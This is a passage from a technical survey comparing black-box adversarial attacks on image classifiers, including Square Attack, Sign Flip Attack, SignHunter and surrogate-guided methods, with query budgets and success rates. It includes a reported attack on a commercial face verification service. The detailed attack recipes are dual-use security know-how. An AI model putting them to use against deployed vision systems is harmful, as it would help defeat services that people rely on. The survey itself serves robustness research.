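Single flips are too slow for larger images. On an ImageNet input, which has 150,528 components, 10,000 queries achieve only 6% of FGSM's rise. A practical attack has to change many components per query and still have a good chance of improving the score.

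### How Square Attack works

Square Attack searches for perturbations by changing one square patch of the image at a time. It needs the model's scores but no gradient, and tries to lower the true class's margin over the highest-scoring other class. The model misclassifies the image when this margin is negative.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random.
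2. Take the current patch size from a fixed schedule, and place a square of that size at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random, and give every component of the patch in that channel this value.
4. Clip the image to the valid pixel range and query the model.
5. Keep the patch if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise restore the old values. Return to step 2 until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

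The initial patch covers a share p of the image, by default 5%, or a 50 × 50 pixel square in a 224 × 224 image. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, so the last patches are 3 × 3 pixels. The large early patches make coarse changes, which the smaller ones then refine. On ImageNet photographs that took many queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues saw the margin fall gradually, rarely by much from a single patch.

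A later patch can also cover an earlier one, so the attack can correct a poor choice. SimBA, another random search, adds small steps in directions that are all perpendicular to each other, so no later step can undo an earlier one. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests with a Euclidean limit, SimBA's success rate stopped rising after a while, but Square Attack's kept rising.

Square Attack uses only +ε and −ε in its starting perturbation and its patches, so it stays at the corners of the l-infinity ball, apart from clipping. Every query therefore tests a perturbation of almost the full permitted size, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a step size.

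### Why patches suit convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies small filters, for example 3 × 3 pixels, at every position of the image. A filter's output can change most if the perturbation covers all of its inputs. A patch of 10 × 10 pixels contains 64 complete 3 × 3 windows. With the same area, a 5 × 20 rectangle contains 54 and a 2 × 50 strip contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that shapes as close as possible to a square contain the most windows for a given area. This argument concerns the largest possible effect on the first layer, which a random patch may not achieve.

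Using one sign per colour channel helps if neighbouring components of the gradient tend to have the same sign. If the slope is the same for all 100 components of a patch in one channel, moving them all by 2ε in one direction changes a linear loss by 200ε times the slope. If each component moves up or down at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the average size of the change is only about 16ε times the slope. A single random sign moves the loss the wrong way half the time, but the search rejects those patches.

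The researchers tested both choices on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. All the versions in the table fooled the model on every image it had classified correctly, so the versions differ only in speed.

| Pixels changed in one query | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Unstructured noise | 393 | 132 |
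| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Unstructured noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square matters most. Even with independent signs, it lowers the average number of queries from 401 to 153. Using one sign per channel lowers the average further to 73, but has little effect when the pixels are scattered. The stripes mainly help with easy images, which is why they lower the median more than the average.

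Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a version with independent signs eventually reaches points where the gradient is close to zero, if the loss is smooth. The proof ignores the limit ε and does not cover the final attack, which is faster but uses patches of one sign. If the gradient's signs alternate like a checkerboard, for example, a 2 × 2 patch of one sign has no first-order effect on the loss.

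### Square Attack's results on ImageNet

In 2020, Square Attack was the most efficient attack of its kind. The table gives the average number of queries on three ordinary ImageNet models at ε = 0.05, with the failure rate in brackets. Each attack had up to 10,000 queries per image, and the averages exclude images on which it failed.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
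| Bandits (gradient estimation, by Ilyas and colleagues) | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| Corner search by Meunier and colleagues | 424 (2.3%) | 417 (1.2%) | 211 (0.5%) |
| SignHunter (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's sign-flipping attack) | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

SignHunter, the strongest competing attack on average, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 varied by only about two queries between runs with different random seeds.

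On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images, before the search had begun. Franceschi and colleagues found that plain noise is much weaker on VGG-19, a similar network. Random sampling can therefore be effective if neighbouring components change together in a pattern the network is sensitive to.

The perturbation limit was also generous. At 4/255, the average rose to 424 queries on VGG-16, 652 on ResNet-50 and 1,013 on Inception v3, where the attack failed on 5.4% of images. Forcing the model to choose a particular wrong class was harder still, taking an average of 4,584 queries on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, although the attack always succeeded within its limit of 100,000. The researchers used cross-entropy for this task because they suspected that, with the margin, the strongest competing class kept changing during the search,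 so that later patches cancelled earlier ones.

### Sign Flip Attack, which sees only labels

Square Attack needs scores because labels alone don't distinguish a slightly better candidate from a slightly worse one. The Sign Flip Attack, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (2020), uses only labels, so it searches in the opposite order. It starts with a perturbation that fools the model but is too large, then shrinks it.

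1. Start from any image that the model assigns to a wrong class. Move it towards the original by binary search, as far as the model's error allows.
2. Add +α or −α at random to every component, where α is a small step. Clip the result so that the largest permitted change shrinks by α.
3. Keep this smaller perturbation if the model still misclassifies the image.
4. Flip the sign of each component with a small probability, initially 0.1%, and keep the flips if the model still misclassifies the image.
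5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no component changes by more than ε.

Each round takes two queries. The attack raises α and the flip probability when most of its recent attempts succeed, and lowers them when most fail. It also makes small adjustments for individual components after every successful flip step, which gives it some information about which signs not to flip.

Step 4 tries to move the image further from the boundary with the correct class, without shrinking the perturbation, so that the next shrinking step is more likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues explain this with the sign match rate between the current perturbation and a strong adversarial one. The rate is 1 if all signs match, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. This is the same scale as β, because a draw from the sign-biased sampler has an average match rate of β with the gradient sign.

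The explanation also shows why the attack flips only a few signs. Suppose that 60% of the signs already match, so the rate is 0.2. Flipping three random signs then has a 35% chance of raising the rate, because at least two of the three must be wrong for it to rise. Flipping 31 signs, or 1% of a CIFAR-10 image's components, has only about a 13% chance. Most proposals lower the rate in either case, but each failed one uses only one query.

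Chen and colleagues measured a clear rise in the match rate during their attacks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they made the strong perturbation by running PGD from the attack's final result. Any search that ended at that result would probably have become more similar to the strong perturbation along the way.

Sign Flip Attack succeeded on 95.4% of images against an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an l-infinity bound of 8/255 and a limit of 2,000 queries per image. It used 409 queries on average. The best competing attack, HopSkipJump, estimates the gradient's direction from labels. It succeeded on 87.1% of images and averaged 680 queries. Without the flip step, Sign Flip Attack's success rate fell to 9.1%.

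They also tried plain random sampling on CIFAR-10, which succeeded on 43.0% of images with random corners and 18.2% with random points inside the ball. This supports restricting the search to corners but also suggests that the model was easy to fool. By the linear calculation, the best of 2,000 random corners is only as strong as FGSM at about 0.6/255.

On ImageNet, the attack could use up to 20,000 queries at the same perturbation limit. It fooled ResNet-50 on 98.2% of images with an average of 2,712 queries, compared with 96.1% and 4,370 for HopSkipJump. On Inception v3 it reached 92.1%, while no competing attack exceeded 59.4%. For these tests, the researchers chose the flips on a grid with half the resolution in each direction and scaled them up, so neighbouring pixels often changed together. This lowered the average on ResNet-50 from 3,193 queries to 2,712. On Inception v3 it raised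 the success rate by one percentage point but increased the average from 3,759 queries to 4,501.

Attacks need many more queries without scores. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed only 652 queries on an ordinary ResNet-50 at half this perturbation limit. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks generally need dozens of queries, while attacks that use only labels need thousands.

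Sign Flip Attack did worse than gradient attacks on some defended models and better on others. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on 41.6% of images within 100,000 queries, while a gradient attack reached 50.9%. On a defended ImageNet model, it succeeded on 51.3%, compared with 88.0% for PGD. But it beat PGD by 29 and 41 percentage points on two other defences, which suggests that their gradients were misleading. In a test of Tencent's online face verification service, with perturbations limited to 16/255, Sign Flip Attack succeeded on nine of ten pairs of photographs within 5,000 queries, compared with five for the best rival.

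*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the attack depends on a good starting image and that random flips may be less efficient than a more directed search. Other label-only attacks address the second weakness. Liu and colleagues describe RayS as flipping the signs of whole blocks of components, then dividing the blocks into smaller ones. It keeps a flip if the new direction reaches a wrong class at a shorter distance, but measuring that distance takes a binary search for every promising direction. A newer attack, ADBA, uses fewer queries by comparing directions in pairs. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues considered it the state of the art for untargeted l-infinity attacks.

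### Regions that follow the image's colours

Square patches do not depend on the image's content. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) replaced them with superpixels, groups of nearby pixels with similar colours. They compared several ways of dividing images and found that compact regions with little colour variation gave the highest success rates.

Their attack starts with every component of the perturbation set to the same value, either +ε or −ε. It divides the image into up to four superpixels and, in random order, tries flipping the sign of each one in each colour channel. It keeps a flip if the loss does not fall. Once it has tried every region, it divides the image again into up to 16 superpixels, then 64, and so on. In 1,000 queries it can get through nearly all of the level with 256 superpixels, where each superpixel covers about as many pixels as a 14 × 14 square.

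The researchers tested Superpixel Attack on 5,000 images and 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, at ε = 4/255. Its success rate was on average 1.65 percentage points higher than that of the best rival on each model with 100 queries, and 2.10 points higher with 1,000. The gain is small, but Superpixel Attack led on all 19 models at 1,000 queries. The table shows three of these models.

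| Model, 1,000 queries | Superpixel Attack | Square Attack | Parsimonious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 87.3% | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Wong and colleagues' training method) | 60.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Robust Swin-L (a transformer) | 29.9% | 27.4% | 28.2% |

These rates include images that the model gets wrong without an attack. On the ordinary ResNet-50, Superpixel Attack was 2.6 points behind SignHunter after 100 queries. Superpixel Attack's early regions are large, and following the image's colours may matter less at that stage.

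The Parsimonious attack, which flips squares on a fixed grid, did slightly better than Square Attack on most of the robust models. These included both transformers, such as Swin-L, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, so the advantage of Square Attack's freely placed squares may depend on how a model was trained as well as on its architecture.

### Searches that learn from many candidates

Square Attack and Superpixel Attack remember only their best candidate. Consensus-based optimisation keeps a whole group and combines what they have found. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, a study first released in June 2025, applied it to image classifiers. The attack computes a weighted average of its candidates x₁ to x_N,

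c = Σ xₙ·exp(−αf(xₙ)) / Σ exp(−αf(xₙ)),

where f is the score that the attack tries to lower and α controls how strongly better candidates count. At α = 1, a candidate whose score is lower by 2 has 7.4 times the weight. All candidates then move towards c, with random noise in proportion to their distance from it, and the attack projects them back into the ball. The noise shrinks as the candidates come together. The experiments usually had 50 candidates and tested ten of them at each step.

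Roith and colleagues also studied a variant in which all the candidates move directly to c and then spread out again with noise of a fixed size. They proved that, with infinitely many candidates and small steps, this variant approximately follows the gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a standard way to estimate gradients from queries, also approximately follow the gradient, and the two methods performed almost identically in the tests, so there is no sharp line between random search and gradient estimation.

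The original version with 50 candidates did well on easier tasks. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, it always produced the chosen wrong class and averaged 494 queries, compared with 1,822 for NES. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the table again lists average queries and failure rates, with the same perturbation and query limits as in 2020.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
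|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,388 (1.6%) | 1,044 (0.2%) | 729 (0.1%) |
| Consensus-based optimisation, low-resolution noise | 417 (1.5%) | 250 (0.1%) | 140 (0.01%) |
| Consensus-based optimisation, square noise | 227 (1.2%) | 96 (0.0%) | 40 (0.0%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

Replacing the noise with random squares greatly improved the search, but Square Attack still needed slightly fewer queries. This gap is less certain than the gain from squares because Square Attack's figures come from the 2020 paper, which used different images. The choice of what to change in each query seems to matter more here than the method of combining candidates.

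Consensus-based optimisation did worse on ImageNet when it had to make the classifier predict a chosen class. On Inception v3 it failed on 3.5% of images within 100,000 queries and averaged 14,478 queries on the rest, while NES failed on 1.7% and averaged 10,164. Roith and colleagues suggest that averaging the candidates may be part of the problem. If one candidate has +ε in a component and another has −ε, their average is near zero, so the candidates tend to drift away from the corners.

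RIBA, a September 2026 attack from Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach's *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, learns from every earlier query. During the attack, it trains a small network to predict the score of any perturbation. It uses these predictions to adjust a bell curve for each component, then draws its next candidate from those curves. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255, RIBA and Square Attack both always succeeded, averaging 107 and 147 queries respectively, but Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA on this type of model and dataset.

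On ImageNet at ε = 0.05, Square Attack averaged fewer queries than RIBA, with 221 versus 239 on Inception v3 and 204 versus 311 on a vision transformer. RIBA had the lower median on the transformer, 79 versus 102. Krone and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's initial stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. On Inception v3, RIBA did better only on difficult images, averaging 2,069 queries on its hardest 5%, while Square Attack averaged 2,779 on its own hardest 5%. Learning from earlier queries takes time to help, and a good random start may succeed before then.

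### How sign-biased sampling differs

The sign-biased sampler begins with much more information than any of these searches but gains none from its queries.

| Method | Information about the model | What it learns from queries | How components change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-biased sampling | One gradient, then labels | Nothing | Independently |
| Square Attack | Scores | A better current perturbation | Together within a square |
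| Sign Flip Attack | Labels | A better current perturbation and flip probabilities | Independently, or in small groups on ImageNet |
| Superpixel Attack | Scores | A better current perturbation | Together within a superpixel |
| Consensus-based optimisation | Scores | Better positions for all candidates | Independently in each low-resolution cell, or together in squares |

The single-flip calculation shows roughly how many queries the gradient saves. Under a linear loss, a random search needs d·ln(1/(1 − β)) queries to match the average rise from one biased draw. At β = 0.2, that is 685 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 34,000 for an ImageNet image. The gradient takes as much computation as three queries. If the gradient had a constant sign within each of 256 regions per colour channel, the search could flip whole regions and would need only 171 queries on ImageNet. Real gradients are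 less regular, so regional flips cannot correct every sign.

The search has an advantage when the gradient is misleading, because it tests each change on the actual loss. In the four-component example, the best corner differs from FGSM's only in the third sign. A search that starts at the FGSM corner and flips one sign per query needs four queries on average to find the best corner. The sampler at β = 0.6 needs about ten, because it also changes the signs that were already right.

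Independent draws, however, are easier to run in parallel. The sampler can test 1,000 candidates in one batch, while Square Attack needs each result before it can generate the next candidate for the same image. RIBA can work in batches, but it then uses more queries. With eight candidates per batch, it needed 24 batches, or about 192 queries, compared with 107 when it tested one candidate at a time.

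The sampler could also borrow the idea of patches, following or reversing the gradient's signs for a whole patch at once instead of choosing each sign separately. Under a linear loss, this leaves the mean rise unchanged but makes the draws vary more in strength, so the best of many draws tends to be stronger. For a CIFAR-10 image with β = 0.2 and Gaussian slopes, patches of 4 × 4 pixels in each colour channel would make the standard deviation about three times as large. The best of 1,000 draws would then be as strong as an average draw at β = 0.43, compared with β = 0.27 for independent signs.

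## How can an attacker get a sign bias without the model's gradient?

An attacker who cannot compute the model's gradient can estimate its signs from queries or take them from a surrogate model. Some signs will be wrong either way, but the noisy FGSM experiment suggests that a partly correct sign vector often suffices against undefended models.

### Flipping blocks of signs

SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates the gradient's signs from the model's scores. It starts at an arbitrary corner of the l-infinity ball and flips every sign. If the loss falls, it undoes the flip. It then does the same for the first half of the components, the second half, each quarter and so on, until the blocks contain one component each.

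In the four-component example, the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −0.5). Starting with all four signs positive raises a linear loss by 3.5ε. SignHunter first tries flipping all the signs, then the first half, then the second half, and undoes each flip because it lowers the loss. It then tries the components one by one and keeps the flips of the second, which brings the total increase to 5.5ε, and the fourth, which brings it to 6.5ε. This gives the FGSM corner after eight queries. Flipping single components from the start would have taken five. The larger blocks didn't help because each contained a correct sign on a large component and a wrong sign on a small one.

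A full pass takes about 2d queries, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter is then at least as effective as FGSM if the loss is close to linear. Flipping signs one at a time takes only d + 1 queries, but flipping them in blocks makes faster progress at first. If the loss is linear and the slopes follow a bell curve with unrelated signs, N queries with blocks raise the loss by about √(N/(2d)) times as much as FGSM does. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 20% of FGSM's increase after 256 queries, compared with 8% for single flips in a fixed order. Single flips catch up after about d/2 queries, when both methods reach 50%.

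By this calculation, matching an average draw at β = 0.2 takes about 250 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 12,000 for a standard ImageNet image.

### SignHunter's results

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared SignHunter with three attacks that estimate the gradient from queries. NES and the Bandits attack by Ilyas and colleagues estimate the size of each gradient component as well as its sign, while ZO-SignSGD estimates a gradient and then steps along its sign. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows failure rates under l-infinity limits of 12/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, with the average number of queries for successfully attacked images in brackets.

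| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 7% (121) | 2% (579) |
| Bandits | 95% (432) | 7% (1,010) |
| ZO-SignSGD | 37% (161) | 23% (1,055) |
| NES | 37% (313) | 26% (1,536) |

The Bandits result on CIFAR-10 probably reflects poor tuning. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks on an artificial loss function, while SignHunter has no settings to tune. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Switching Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, later ran Bandits on four other CIFAR-10 models at a tighter limit of 8/255, and it succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. SignHunter still needed fewer queries on all four, with averages of 253 to 506 compared with 391 to 1,015 for Bandits. But on one model, SignHunter failed on 8% of images and Bandits on none.

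Under a Euclidean limit on ImageNet, SignHunter failed on 23% of images and Bandits on 11%. SignHunter must change every component by the same amount, while competing attacks can concentrate the change on some components.

The results on defended models are more impressive. In a public challenge, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 with up to 5,000 queries per image. SignHunter lowered its accuracy to 47.2%. PGD with 200 gradients, which take as much computation as about 600 forward passes, lowered it to 45.7%. The best earlier entry, which used a surrogate's gradients and no queries, lowered it only to 63.4%. SignHunter also attacked an ImageNet model that Tramèr and colleagues had trained to withstand perturbations made on surrogates. With perturbations limited to 16/256, the model's error rate was 40.6% after 20 queries and 90.8% after 1,000.

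In support of SignHunter, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly argue that an attacker can find the gradient's signs with fewer queries than the full gradient. If each query revealed how many signs were wrong, finding all d signs would take at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries, or about 265 for a CIFAR-10 image. But a query returns a loss, in which components with larger slopes count for more. In a toy problem with 80 signs, a search designed for exact counts found every sign in 22 queries when all slopes had the same size. When the slopes had two different sizes, it took 51 queries and still got four signs wrong on average.

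SignHunter's success probably has more to do with the perturbations it tries. An attacker could instead measure the slope of the loss in N random directions, at one query each, and average the directions weighted by their slopes. If the loss is linear, the signs of this average achieve √(N/(N + d)) of FGSM's rise, or 28% for a CIFAR-10 image with 256 queries. That is better than SignHunter's 20%, even though this method estimates the whole gradient. In practice, SignHunter has the advantage that every query tests a full-size perturbation and its blocks often cover neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet, its successful attacks took 579 queries on average, when each block still contained about 500 components. If the slopes of those components were unrelated, the perturbation would by then be only 3% as strong as FGSM's. The network must therefore be sensitive to large areas changing together.

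### Blocks that follow a pattern

SignHunter's fixed blocks can combine components that need opposite signs, as in the four-component example. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation and study it in attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. Their attack starts with a pattern of patches and treats every unbroken run of equal signs as one block. Depending on the patch size, this reduces the 150,528 components of an ImageNet image to about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 blocks.

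The attack builds its starting pattern without querying the model. It measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies in the clean image, draws random noise with the same proportions and keeps only the noise's signs. Liu and colleagues measured how far images had to move along several starting patterns before a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The average distance was 20/255 for their pattern and 80/255 for uniform noise.

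They explain this with a theorem that the pattern agrees with the gradient's signs more often than not. The theorem assumes that the noise is correlated with a stand-in for the gradient, but the attack draws the noise without access to the gradient. Every pattern is then as likely as its opposite, so the average agreement must be zero. A more likely explanation is that patterns with large patches change the loss more, in one direction or the other. Random coloured squares did almost as well, at 23/255. The pattern is therefore better noise for a sampler, but not a sign bias.

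### Learning a probability for each sign

The corner search by Meunier and colleagues is the closest published relative of sign-biased sampling for an attacker without gradients. It keeps two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, for each component and draws that component's change with the probability

P(δᵢ = +ε) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(bᵢ)).

The difference between the probabilities of +ε and −ε is tanh((aᵢ − bᵢ)/2). This has the same form as the smooth rule βᵢ = tanh(|gᵢ|/τ), with learned numbers in place of the gradient. Both signs are equally likely when aᵢ and bᵢ are equal, and the probability of one sign approaches 1 as the gap between them grows.

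An evolution strategy adjusts the numbers by repeatedly drawing a group of candidates and moving towards the best of them. The version Meunier and colleagues used for corners has four steps.

1. Draw several sets of values for a and b from bell curves, one curve for each number.
2. Draw a corner from each set's probabilities and query the model.
3. Rank the sets by the loss of their corners.
4. Move the centres of the bell curves towards the best sets, adjust their widths and repeat.

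To reduce the number of values to learn, the attack divides the image into square tiles and gives all the pixels in a tile the same change. With 30 tiles along each side, the 89,401 pixels of an Inception v3 input image become 900 tiles.

The table gives results for ordinary Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The "inside the ball" versions learn the size of each change as well as its sign. With full covariance, the search also learns which tiles should change together.

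| Method | Tiles per side | Average queries | Median queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sign probabilities | 30 | 424 | 20 | 97.7% |
| Learned sign probabilities | 50 | 485 | 38 | 97.4% |
| Inside the ball | 30 | 533 | 189 | 97.2% |
| Inside the ball, full covariance | 50 | 630 | 259 | 99.2% |
| Inside the ball, no learning | 30 | 568 | 6 | 37.9% |
| Parsimonious attack | – | 702 | 222 | 98.4% |

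With the same tiles, searches inside the ball succeeded on 97.2% of images with learning and 37.9% without it. Meunier and colleagues did not make the same comparison for corners, where sampling without learning should do better because every change has the full size.

The low median query counts come more from the tiles than from learning. On VGG-16, half of the successful attacks with learned probabilities took two queries or fewer, too few for the search to have learned anything. A single draw of tiled noise often fooled all three networks tested, though it fooled Inception v3 less often than ResNet-50 or VGG-16. The same number of tiles worked best for every network and noise level.

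The attack with learned probabilities did worse on harder tasks. At ε = 0.01, it succeeded on 71.3% of images, compared with 80.3% for the Parsimonious attack. When it had to produce a particular wrong class at ε = 0.05, with up to 100,000 queries, it succeeded on only 64.2%. The same type of evolution strategy succeeded on 94.0% when it searched inside the ball instead of only at the corners. Meunier and colleagues blame the restriction to corners for the lower success rates, but the Parsimonious attack also searches corners and always produced the chosen class. Noise in the scores is a better explanation. The loss at one random corner is a poor measure of the probabilities used to draw it, so a good set of probabilities can rank low because of an unlucky draw.

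Tiles that are too coarse can also lower a search's success rate. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/256, the search inside the ball with full covariance succeeded on 30.4% of images with 10 tiles per side and 40.2% with 20, but the average number of queries rose from 363 to 1,676. Using 32 tiles per side, which means no tiling for CIFAR-10, took 2,311 queries and did not improve the success rate further. PGD with 20 steps succeeded on 36% of images, and the Parsimonious attack on 42%.

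### Borrowing a direction from a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient takes no queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* works out how good a surrogate must be to help an attack that sees only labels and otherwise relies on random directions. The true gradient in this case is that of the distance to the decision boundary. If α is the surrogate gradient's cosine similarity with it, adding one surrogate improves the estimate when

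α² > 2/(πd),

assuming that the attack tests far fewer directions than the input has components. The threshold for α is 0.014 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002 for a standard ImageNet image. A random direction has the same similarity on average if its sign is ignored, so the surrogate only has to be better than one random guess. A surrogate that points backwards can also help, because this attack measures how the distance changes along the surrogate's direction. A sampler that simply copied the signs would go the wrong way.

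Meeting this condition does not guarantee a large gain. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, measured the gain in their Biased Boundary Attack, which also sees only labels. It starts from an image of the class that it wants the model to predict and moves towards the original image while keeping that prediction. Before each move, it takes a random sideways step to get further from the boundary. The bias changes the direction of that step to

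(1 − w) × random direction + w × surrogate gradient,

after removing the part of the gradient that points directly away from the original image. As with the bias strength described earlier, w = 1 gives a PGD step on the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

This w biases the signs more strongly than the same value of β. If the surrogate's direction is a sign vector, each component of the mixture matches the surrogate's sign with probability Φ(w/(1 − w)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. At w = 0.5, 84% of the signs match on average, which corresponds to β = 0.68. At w = 0.3, the corresponding β is 0.33.

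Brunner and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as successful if the Euclidean distance from the original image fell below 25.89. Changing every component by 0.05 gives this distance, but individual components could change by more, so these are not l-infinity results. They also tested smooth, low-frequency noise and a mask that concentrated changes where the current image differed most from the original.

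| Biases in use | Success after 10,000 queries | Success after 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 33% |
| Surrogate | 29% | 38% |
| Smooth noise | 47% | 57% |
| Smooth noise and mask | 72% | 80% |
| Smooth noise, mask and surrogate | 69% | 85% |

Adding the surrogate to the other two biases helped little. The median fell only from 5,485 queries to 5,432, and success after 10,000 queries was slightly lower with the surrogate than without it. The surrogate was weak, since a PGD attack that relied on its gradients succeeded on only 9% of images. The random part of each step let the biased attack continue where PGD got stuck. Even so, the surrogate could make the result worse. For one photograph of a cello, the attack ended with a larger perturbation when the surrogate was its only bias than when it had no bias.

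A stronger pair of surrogates, one of them adversarially trained, helped much more against defended models in a 2018 competition. After 1,000 queries per image, the median Euclidean distance was 20.2 without bias, 15.1 with smooth noise, and 9.5 with both smooth noise and surrogate gradients at w = 0.5.

### Checking the surrogate before following it

An attacker who can see the target model's scores can check whether the surrogate's gradient signs are right. SWITCH, the attack by Ma and colleagues, does this at every step. Under an l-infinity limit, it moves each component of the input by 0.01 in the direction of the surrogate gradient's sign, then queries the target model. It accepts the step if the loss has not fallen. Otherwise, one version of the attack takes the opposite step, and the other follows the gradient of another surrogate, chosen at random from a set of 13 or 15.

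On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the surrogate's step lowered the loss about 41% of the time in the version that reverses direction. The opposite step raised the loss in only 50–53% of these cases, though it would always have done so if the loss were linear. In the rest, neither step raised the loss, which suggests that the loss curved down on both sides. Another surrogate's gradient raised the loss in 76–79% of cases, so a new direction was usually more useful than a reversal.

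Switching also saved queries. On a DenseNet-121 with a limit of 8/255, successful attacks averaged 685 queries when SWITCH always followed the same surrogate, 322 with reversals and 167 with changes of surrogate. The table lists success rates for the version that changes surrogate and for two attacks that have no surrogate, all under the same l-infinity limit and with up to 10,000 queries. Average queries on successful images are in brackets.

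| Target model | SWITCH | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28 (CIFAR-10) | 98.5% (36) | 100% (506) | 99.9% (403) |
| PyramidNet-272 (CIFAR-10) | 87.9% (203) | 99.4% (379) | 100% (332) |
| DenseNet-121 (TinyImageNet) | 94.4% (167) | 99.5% (201) | 100% (160) |
| ResNeXt-101, 32×4d (TinyImageNet) | 87.7% (265) | 98.6% (581) | 99.4% (396) |

SWITCH is very fast when its surrogates resemble the target, with a median of three queries on WRN-28. But the averages leave out the images on which it failed. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, SWITCH averages about 185 queries on WRN-28 and Square Attack about 410. On ResNeXt-101, SWITCH does worse, averaging about 1,460 queries compared with about 450 for Square Attack.

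The Euclidean results look much better, with success on every CIFAR-10 image after an average of two queries. But the limit of 4.6 was also far looser, because a perturbation of that length can change every component of a CIFAR-10 image by about 21/255.

SWITCH copies every sign of the gradient it follows, so its only randomness is the choice of surrogate. On images where every surrogate misleads the attack, the attacker could instead draw signs at random with a lower β. The earlier linear calculation supports this for very weak gradients, but no published test of SWITCH appears to include it.

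### Should the bias differ between components?

Estimated signs are more reliable for some pixels than for others. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* (2026) finds that when an attack estimates directions from labels with a limited number of queries, the estimates are reliable for only a small set of important pixels. Random fluctuations dominate the estimates for most of the others.

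The averaging method described above shows why, even with scores. After N random probes, the error in the estimated slope has nearly the same standard deviation for every component, about ‖g‖₂/√N. The estimated sign is therefore correct with probability

pᵢ = Φ(|gᵢ|√N/‖g‖₂).

With 500 probes of a CIFAR-10 image, the chance of estimating the sign correctly is 66% for a gradient component of typical (root-mean-square) size and 89% for one three times as large. For a standard ImageNet image, the chances are only 52% and 57%.

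It seems natural to give the reliable signs a stronger bias, but an attacker who makes many draws also benefits from variety. If the loss is linear, the best draw is strongest on average when

βᵢ = c(2pᵢ − 1)/|gᵢ|,

with a maximum of 1, where c is the same for all components. A more reliable sign deserves more bias, while a larger slope calls for less, because changing the signs of large components produces most of the variation between draws. When the probes are few, 2pᵢ − 1 grows roughly in proportion to |gᵢ|. The two effects then cancel, and a single β for all components is close to the best choice.

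If a surrogate's sign errors are unrelated to the sizes of the slopes, the formula instead gives large components less bias than small ones. The size-based rules for a known gradient, which improve the average draw rather than the best of many, do the opposite. Giving large components more bias makes sense if their signs are disproportionately reliable or if the attacker can make only a few draws.

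*Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* addresses uneven reliability by changing the sizes of the perturbation's components. Important pixels tend to move further during an attack, so its method, Sensitivity-Aware Rescaling, uses the size of each pixel's current perturbation to estimate its importance and shrinks the changes to less important pixels. The resulting perturbations were smaller and less visible for the same number of queries. Under an l-infinity limit, though, shrinking one component does not let another grow, and at a corner all the changes have the same size, so their sizes don't show which pixels are important. Meunier and colleagues' learned probabilities could be used instead, since a probability far from one half marks a component for which one sign has consistently done better in the queries.

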